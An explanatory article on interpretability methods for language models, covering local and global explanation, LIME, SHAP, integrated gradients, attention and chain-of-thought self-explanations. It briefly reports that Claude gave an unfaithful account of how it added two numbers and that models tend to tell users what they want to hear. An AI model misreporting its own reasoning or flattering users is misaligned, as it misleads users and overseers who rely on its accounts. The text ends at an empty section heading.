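# Global and Local Explanation of Large Language Models, and Why Neither Is Fully Trusted

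## Language models as black boxes and the two scopes of explanation

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that computes what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now use them for medical and legal questions as well as homework. An explanation of a language model can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for why the model produced a particular output from a particular prompt, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour on every possible prompt.

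This difficulty is newer than artificial intelligence. Unlike language models, the early 1970s program MYCIN used rules written by people to diagnose blood infections, and it could list the rules behind a particular diagnosis.

### From a prompt to the next token

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It swaps each token for a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a central step in each layer is attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explainability of Large Language Models* how attention replaces the list at each position with a weighted sum over the positions in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can take up information from the noun that "it" refers to. Another step then transforms each list separately. After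 the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights (also called parameters) are set during training, when an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Later rounds of training adjust them further, partly based on human ratings of the model's answers. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every user and every prompt. Activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes afresh each time. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If its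 inputs on the next prompt are 0 and 5, the same weights give −5.

Each step in a language model's computation is simple, but the number of steps makes the whole hard to understand. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) already put the number of parameters in the trillions, and a model performs billions of computations for each word it produces.

### Secret models and incomprehensible ones

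People call a system a black box when they can see its outputs but the way it reaches them is hidden or not understood. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a model may be a black box. A company may keep it secret, or it may be too complicated for any human to understand.

Rudin's main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is proprietary but may not be very complicated, since a list of three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately. Publishing the formula would make COMPAS much less of a black box.

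The user of a commercial chatbot is in the same position as a defendant facing COMPAS, because the company keeps the weights on its own servers and the user sees only text. Publishing the weights would not help much. Several companies release theirs, and anyone who downloads such a model can inspect every weight and record every activation, but this long list of numbers does not by itself explain the model's output. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that developers typically have the parameter values and are still often the first to call for explanations. The paper uses a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts one could cite to explain what it did. Individual weights are often the wrong parts to cite, because networks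 learn to represent abstract properties of their data, and these representations do not correspond neatly to single weights. The weights also interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of many others.

Developers have been frank about this. Anthropic, which trains Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". In September 2026, the journalists VandeHei and Allen reported in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to find out what its own AI is doing.

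Researchers dispute how opaque language models are. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now holds that most neurons (the individual units of a network) are readable, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. Cammarata's earlier work had helped establish the view that networks are tangled. Even if he is right now, someone who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to work out how millions of them combine.

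### One input, some inputs, every input

*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), defines a local explanation as an account of how a model makes a prediction for a specific input, and a global explanation as one that gives a broad understanding of how the model works overall. Symbols make "broad" and "overall" somewhat more precise. If f is the model, X is the set of all possible prompts and x is one prompt, then f(x) is the model's output on x. (The software picks tokens partly at random, so for simplicity f(x) here means the most probable next token.) A local explanation takes f and one particular x, and accounts for f(x). A global explanation takes f alone, and its claims must hold for every x in X. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* by Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) similarly defines the global version of a local question by removing the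 particular x and requiring the answer to hold for all inputs.

An explanation of a group of inputs, such as all prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers or all questions about drug doses, falls between these two. It must hold for every x in some subset A of X. The explanation is local if A contains a single prompt and global if A is all of X, so scope is a matter of degree. Many methods called "local" actually cover a small group. Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example, define a local explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f in a neighbourhood of x, meaning x and prompts that differ slightly from it.

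Definitions of global explanation vary more. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines the task as finding a second predictor, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, that people can understand and that mimics the black box on all inputs. For language models, Atakishiyev and colleagues require an account of what role each of the model's components plays and how the components combine to give f(x). They note that "global" and "mechanistic" are sometimes used as synonyms. The two terms should be kept separate, because an explanation can describe a model's internals without covering all its inputs, and the reverse is also possible. Tracing the activations behind one answer gives an internal explanation with local scope, while a researcher with no access to the weights can fit a decision tree to thousands of outputs and offer it as an account of the whole model.

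### An alarm with three inputs

The two scopes can differ greatly even for a very small model. Suppose a hospital monitor raises an alarm if a patient has both fever and low blood pressure, or if bacteria grow from the patient's blood sample (a positive blood culture). These three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible combinations.

| Fever | Low blood pressure | Positive culture | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
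| no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| no | no | yes | **yes** |
| yes | no | yes | **yes** |
| no | yes | yes | **yes** |
| yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

Suppose the alarm goes off for a patient with fever and low blood pressure but no positive culture. One exact way to explain this is with what Bassan and colleagues call a sufficient reason, which is a set S of inputs such that, if those inputs keep their actual values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take. In symbols, f(xₛ; zᵣ) = f(x) for every z, where xₛ holds the patient's own values for the inputs in S and zᵣ holds arbitrary values for the rest. For this patient, {fever, low blood pressure} is sufficient because the alarm sounds whether or not the culture is positive, but neither input is sufficient alone. For another patient, whose only sign is a positive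 culture, {culture} is sufficient.

Both explanations are correct, but neither reveals the rule. Three yes-or-no inputs allow 256 possible rules. Under 36 of them, {fever, low blood pressure} would be a sufficient reason for the first patient, and neither finding would be sufficient alone. A doctor who hears only that explanation cannot tell which of the 36 rules is in use and has no reason to suspect that the culture matters.

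For a global explanation, the same set S must be sufficient for every patient. {Fever, low blood pressure} fails because the second patient's alarm stops if the culture turns negative. Any set that leaves out fever or blood pressure fails on the first patient, so only the full set of three works. Bassan and colleagues prove that this smallest global set is always unique and contains exactly the inputs that are indispensable to the output in at least one case. Minimal local explanations need not be unique. A patient with all three signs has two minimal sufficient reasons, {fever, low blood pressure} and {culture}, with no mathematical basis for preferring either. In the worst case, the number of minimal reasons for a single case grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of inputs. At n = 20, that expression is about 234,000.

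Knowing that all three inputs matter is not enough to determine the rule, because 218 different rules have the same global set, including one that sounds the alarm only when all three signs are present. A full description has to list the combinations that set off the alarm: fever with low blood pressure, or a positive culture. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the entries on such a list global abductive explanations, because they refer to the outcome and not to any particular patient. Each entry becomes a local explanation when it is true of a particular patient, a connection that *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) makes explicit.

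So local explanations can be combined to narrow down how a model behaves overall. Together, the two patients' explanations rule out all but two of the 256 candidates, and those two differ only for a patient with no signs. This works because there are only three inputs, but a language model has far too many possible prompts for anyone to cover this way.

### Post-hoc explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

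Anyone can read the alarm rule. Rudin argues that models for high-stakes decisions should be readable by design too, constrained to a form such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms, so that the model is its own explanation. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, where a separate method explains a model that is already trained. Rudin's evidence that readable models can match opaque ones comes mostly from tables of meaningful quantities such as age and past convictions. Language models start from raw text and learn their own features, and nobody has yet built a readable model with comparable abilities, so explanations of language models are mostly post hoc.

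A post-hoc explanation can match every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model computes them. For the patient with all three signs, the monitor's software might check the culture first and stop if it is positive. {Fever, low blood pressure} would still be a sufficient reason for the alarm, even though the software never checked either sign. Rudin gives a more serious example. Criminal history and age correlate with race in American data, so a model that uses race could imitate the predictions of one that does not. Someone who treated the imitation as an explanation would wrongly report that the original model had predicted an arrest because of the defendant's race.

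Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what made the model produce its output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on keeping the two apart and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

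Checking whether explanations improve users' decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model reached its answer.

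Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using one path of computation that approximates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation is plausible because it correctly describes a way to add, but it does not describe how Claude did it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training may encourage such explanations, since human raters can reward an explanation for sounding right but have no way to reward it for matching the computation.

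Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and that if a tenth of explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any particular one. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an approximation loses information, but they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or for neighbourhoods of similar inputs, and to use a method where it is faithful enough. Their proposal seems more workable for language models, but little is known about where each method is faithful enough. Researchers cannot compare an explanation with the model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions from these tests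 can vary across tasks and models.

### Who wants which scope

A clinician at the bedside when the alarm sounds needs a local explanation. If the culture triggered the alarm, the clinician might check whether the sample was contaminated; if the blood pressure did, they might check the cuff. The patient's question is also local, though worded differently. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, suggests that an analogy may best serve a patient using a diagnostic chatbot, while a developer looking for a fault wants scores for the parts of the input. Patients may also want grounds for contesting a decision, and an analogy is poorly suited to providing them.

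A regulator asks how the monitor will behave in future cases, including whether it ever stays silent for a dangerously ill patient and whether it treats old patients differently from young ones. Individual explanations cannot settle such questions unless they cover all the relevant cases, so the regulator needs a global explanation, or at least one for a well-defined group. Developers need a local explanation to track down a reported error and a wider one to judge whether the repair has broken something elsewhere. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2020 survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

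The same person can need different scopes of explanation at different times. A clinician who joins the committee deciding whether the hospital should buy the monitor has to ask the same questions as the regulator, and an explanation of last night's alarm will not answer them.

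## Local explanation by scoring the words of the prompt

A clinician who wants to know why a model flagged a patient can ask which parts of the notes mattered most. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. For a language model the parts may be tokens, words or whole sentences, and software usually displays the scores by colouring the text. (On a medical scan it colours the image instead, which makes a saliency map.)

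### Deleting words

The most direct way to score a part of the prompt, such as a word, is to delete it, run the model again and see how the output changes. If f(x) is the output on the full prompt and x₋ᵢ is the prompt without part i, the score of part i is f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ). This method, called leave-one-out, takes n + 1 runs for a prompt with n parts and needs no access to the model's weights.

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and estimates the risk of a heart attack. The notes contain the phrase "no chest pain", which the software splits into "no" and "chest pain". The rest of the notes stays the same.

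| Parts left in the notes | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 |
| "no" only | 0.28 |
| "chest pain" only | 0.80 |
| both | 0.10 |

Deleting "no" raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.80, so "no" scores −0.70. Deleting "chest pain" raises it from 0.10 to 0.28, so "chest pain" scores −0.18. The negative signs make sense because each part helps keep the risk low, but the sizes are harder to interpret. They add up to −0.88, yet deleting both parts changes the risk by only 0.20. Leave-one-out can also understate a finding's importance. If the notes mention a decisive finding twice, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, so both would score zero.

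### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes words in many random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a method for any classifier. The software makes a large number of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the model on all of them. It gives each copy a weight π that is larger the more the copy resembles the original. Then it fits a linear surrogate model

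g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the copy and 0 if it is not. The fit makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible, using only a limited number of words so that a person can read the result. The coefficients w₁ to wₙ are the scores.

With two parts there are only four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, the best linear formula for the heart-attack model starts at 0.47, subtracts 0.36 if "no" is present and adds 0.16 if "chest pain" is present. It is wrong by 0.17 on every copy, including the real notes, where it gives 0.27 instead of 0.10. No linear formula can do much better, because "no" reverses the effect of "chest pain" and a linear formula must give "chest pain" the same effect whether or not "no" is present.

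The scores also depend on the weights π. If the copies with one part missing count half as much as the original, and the copy with both missing counts a tenth as much, the scores become −0.56 for "no" and −0.04 for "chest pain". The score for "chest pain" has changed sign although the model and the notes are the same. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear surrogate may not be faithful where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggested showing users how well the surrogate fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

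### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from the 1950s for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the parts of the prompt. Start with all the parts missing and put them back one at a time, recording how much the output changes as each one arrives. The change depends on which parts are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

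φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out part i. Here v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The factorial factor is the fraction of the n! orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before part i.

For "no" and "chest pain" there are two orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when "no" arrives | Change when "chest pain" arrives |
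|---|---|---|
| "no", then "chest pain" | 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02 | 0.10 − 0.28 = −0.18 |
| "chest pain", then "no" | 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 | 0.80 − 0.30 = +0.50 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.36** | **+0.16** |

The two scores add up to −0.20, the difference between the risk with both parts (0.10) and the risk with neither (0.30). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, for a given definition of a missing part, only Shapley values combine this property with two others. The first is that a part absent from the input scores zero. The second is that a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination.

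Even so, a clinician reading these scores sees chest pain listed as raising the risk of a patient who has none. The +0.16 is the average of +0.50 and −0.18. The +0.50 comes from adding "chest pain" to notes without the word "no", which would describe a different patient. This patient's notes contain "no", and adding "chest pain" to them lowers the risk by 0.18.

The same numbers also follow from the separate and combined effects of the two parts. On its own, "no" changes the risk by −0.02 and "chest pain" changes it by +0.50. Together they change it by −0.20, which is 0.68 lower than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits this −0.68 equally, so "chest pain" ends up with 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16. But the −0.68 exists only because the two parts form a phrase, so the half assigned to each part is not a property of that part alone.

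Treating "no chest pain" as a single part solves the problem here, since its score is then 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues did the same in their example of a flu diagnosis, where "no fatigue" was one item and counted against flu. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when some features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed. Someone still has to choose the groups, however. In "denies chest pain, nausea or breathlessness", the word "denies" negates all three symptoms, and a long medical record has many such sentences.

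### Integrated gradients

Anyone with access to a network's weights can also compute gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each of those numbers has its own gradient.

Gradients at the input itself can miss what mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

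IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the correct value. Like Shapley values, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The method also takes little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

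Integrated gradients may not help with "no chest pain". The simplest smooth formula that matches all four risks is 0.30 − 0.02a + 0.50b − 0.68ab, where a and b measure how far "no" and "chest pain" are present, from 0 to 1. For this formula, integrated gradients again give −0.36 for "no" and +0.16 for "chest pain".

The two methods give different scores on other functions. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0, integrated gradients give the whole score to the first input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. They had hoped to prove that only integrated gradients meet certain conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom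 and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected versions of these claims. Such proofs show which method follows from which conditions, but not whether a clinician needs those conditions.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are an appealing source of explanations because the model already computes them. Atakishiyev and colleagues explain that each position in a Transformer has a "query" and a "key", both lists of numbers. The model multiplies a position's query with the keys of the positions it can draw on and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. A large weight seems to indicate that a word mattered.

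Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this using recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on tasks ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries. Attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On most of the classification tasks, the average rank correlation with gradients was around 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement), and on one set of newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. They also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the substitute weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

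Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights for one text at a time, detached from the network that normally computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train whole adversarial models that made the same predictions with different attention, but the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights, which suggests that ordinary attention carried some real information about which words matter. On the anaemia records, the adversarial weights worked as well as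 the ordinary ones.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one. That is reasonable, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether the model needed the word "waste". *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites an experiment in which researchers removed words to see how soon the decision flipped. They found that attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone.

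*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides argued mainly from experiments. Those experiments were on small classifiers, and attention is harder to interpret in large Transformers. After the first layer, the list at each position already contains information from other words, so a large weight on the position of "pain" may be bringing in information about "no". *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) described attention-based scores as simple but often unreliable.

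### When the output is a long text

The heart-attack model outputs one number, and all of these formulas need one. A chatbot outputs text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several ways to turn an answer into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, one can take the original answer, y₁ to yₗ, and compute how probable it remains after a change to the prompt:

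S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

If only the text is visible, we can measure how similar the new answer is to the old one. The choice of similarity measure can matter a great deal. A crude measure would count "take the tablets" and "do not take the tablets" as nearly the same answer because they share most of their words. The alternative is to score each word of the prompt separately for each word of the answer, but a 300-word prompt and a 200-word answer then produce 60,000 scores.

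Exact Shapley values also take far too much computation. A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, and the formula uses the model's output on every one. Twenty sentences have about a million subsets, and 300 words have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice the software samples some of the subsets, which is still slow. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* reports that an earlier study built on SHAP could handle only about 100 examples, while a variant based on LIME reached tens of thousands.

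A further problem is that the words in an ordinary sentence depend on one another. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over all inputs that share the parts in S, with the gaps filled by whatever is likely in that context. This is hard to compute, so implementations often assume that the parts are independent and fill the gaps without regard to the parts in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the parts are independent.

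Deletion also creates prompts that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A model trained on normal sentences may respond to the broken grammar as well as the missing words, and the score combines both effects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effect of changing the input, and the changes are of a kind included in the model's training. By this definition, gradient methods fail the first condition because the effect of a tiny change does not match the effect of removing a word. Deletion methods fail the second unless the model's training included text with gaps.

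### Versions made for language models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduced the computation needed by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only the important ones into phrases or words. Their version of SHAP removes only parts close to the one it is scoring, and their version of LIME makes a fixed number of altered prompts per part, such as ten, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. On summaries and questions about a passage, these versions found the parts that mattered to the output more often than two existing tools did, and a test with human readers gave broadly similar results. The largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

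LIME-LLM repairs broken text by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace each combination of missing words and leave the other words unchanged. Half of the 20 new texts are meant to keep the classifier's answer and half to change it. Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 sentences, measuring how often a word that people had marked as important outranked one they had not. A random ranking would score 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on film reviews, against 0.665 for integrated gradients. On ungrammatical sentences it scored 0.598, 135% better than ordinary LIME but not far above chance.

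A serious weakness of this test is that it measures plausibility, since it compares the scores with the words people consider important. If the model used the wrong words, a faithful explanation would look bad. The test also used only sentences that the classifier, a small model called BERT, had classified correctly. Fluent text does not solve the chest-pain problem either. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" already leaves a natural phrase, but it now describes a patient who has chest pain.

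*TokenShapley* (2025) links each token of an answer to the documents that the model received with the question. To avoid evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets, it computes Shapley values for a different kind of model, which predicts the next token by looking up similar passages. A fast method gives exact values for this look-up model, but how well they describe the language model depends on how closely the two models match.

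Models that write out their reasoning are also difficult to explain because a word in the prompt may affect the final answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this influence through the text the model has already written. Its graphs connect pieces of text, not the model's internal features. On two sets of questions, with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, adding the graph improved faithfulness in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. The tests altered the input in order of the scores and measured how the output changed. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a comparison with human opinion does, but it still relies on altered prompts.

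### Baselines and disagreement

Every score depends on the baseline that the actual input is compared with, and people who see only coloured words rarely know what that baseline is. Suppose the software fills the gaps in the notes with the words of a routine check-up, and this lowers the risk with both parts missing from 0.30 to 0.05. If the other three risks stay the same, the Shapley value of "chest pain" rises from 0.16 to about 0.29. The sum of the scores also changes from −0.20 to +0.05, because the risk for the full notes is now above the baseline instead of below it.

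Text has no obviously correct baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended setting every number in each token's list to zero, though they admitted that a list of zeros does not correspond to any valid input. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still includes the unclear choice of baseline among the limitations of SHAP on language models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared two baselines for integrated gradients on tables of data. One generally did worse, but they saw no way to know in advance which would suit a given task. They also cite work showing that if SHAP fills gaps with what is likely in context, it can give large scores to features the model does not use.

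Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements at work. They also compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. When the methods each ranked the 11 most important words for a news classifier, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the words at the same rank. Agreement was much better on image regions, where the rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was about 0.90. The news classifier was a small recurrent network, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. However, the study also found that methods disagreed more when there were more features, and a long prompt has many.

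They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether explanations are more reliable when several methods agree on them. The test used a model's internal features, which are directions in its activations that respond to recognisable concepts. The researchers changed these features directly and compared the effects with the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and two simpler methods. Agreement between methods did not track agreement with the actual effects, and most of the apparent links between scores and effects disappeared after statistical correction. Scores for single inputs retained some information about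 the direction of an effect, but averaging the scores over many inputs removed it.

People can also manipulate such explanations, changing the scores almost at will while barely changing the predictions.

### What a score can reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can infer from these scores. It applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

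Suppose a model estimates the risk of a side effect from a single input, the dose of a drug. The estimate is 0.1 at the baseline of no drug and 0.4 at 5 mg, so completeness requires the dose to have a score of +0.3. Between those two points, the estimate might rise steadily, or it might peak at 3 mg and be falling by 5 mg. The score is the same in both cases, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether a slightly higher dose would raise the estimate.

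The general theorem covers models with many inputs. For any score an input could receive and any way a model could respond to small changes in that input, some model has both. Therefore, no test based only on the scores can be guaranteed to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, better than a coin flip. In symbols, sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1, where the two terms are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for each kind. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes and that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it normally is for neural networks.

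Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about every possible model might have little bearing on the models people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

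None of these models was a language model, and the proof assumes inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. Even with such inputs, removing a phrase with a positive Shapley value can raise the risk, though it is easy to assume the opposite. "Chest pain" has a Shapley value of +0.16, but removing it from the notes raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.28.

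### Narrow questions and stated baselines

Attribution has helped expose models that rely on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the post headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly found that a model for classifying questions treated the name "charles" as a sign that the answer should be yes or no. In both cases the developers were looking for words that should not matter, and a rough score was enough to identify words they could then check.

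Scores are also easier to defend when the model's output is naturally a number. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values with a fixed baseline to financial text, using a language model that outputs a measure of risk. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline, and an analyst can compare them with what financial theory predicts. The paper lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

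Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report theirs, including the baseline and what it means for a feature to be missing. The checklist would help a reader see when two conflicting explanations answer different questions, but it would not make either explanation relevant to the reader's own question.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling that question first and then running the model as many times as it takes to answer it. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, but some questions need far fewer. A clinician who wants to know how much the estimate depends on the absence of chest pain can replace "no chest pain" with "chest pain" and run the model once more. The estimated risk rises from 0.10 to 0.80, and the clinician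 doesn't need to divide that difference among the words.

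## Local explanation in the model's own words

Asking a chatbot why it gave its answer is an easier way to get a local explanation than scoring the words of the prompt. The model's written reply, called a self-explanation, can express that the absence of chest pain mattered, which separate scores for "no" and "chest pain" could not.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This often helps them with hard questions, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains by rewarding them for correct final answers. Researchers often read these chains as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model.

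### Before and after the answer

When a model answers a prompt x with a and we then ask for its reasons, it generates an explanation e with probability p(e | x, a). When it reasons first, it generates a chain of reasoning c with probability p(c | x), and then the answer a with probability p(a | x, c). The chain may influence the answer, but the explanation cannot, because the model generates it after the answer.

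The model writes both texts the same way it writes everything else, one likely token after another. No separate component looks up which activations led to the answer. The training data contain many human explanations of diagnoses and sums, so the model has learned what such explanations look like. If it has just judged a heart attack unlikely, "because the patient has no chest pain" is a probable continuation whether or not that detail affected the judgement.

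*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, and that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. It also argues that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, which seems slightly too strong. Attention lets a model draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, so some information about how it reached an answer may be available when it explains that answer, though the explanation does not necessarily use it.

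A chain of thought can be part of the computation because the software feeds each written token back into the model. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it must produce the next token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then only has to add the two numbers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes parts of the attention mechanism that carry interim results forward, using the text as external memory. It also describes models that simultaneously try to solve the problem directly from the question, with the two routes merging in later layers. A chain can therefore include steps the model actually used and still omit a shortcut that contributed to the answer.

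### Planting a hint

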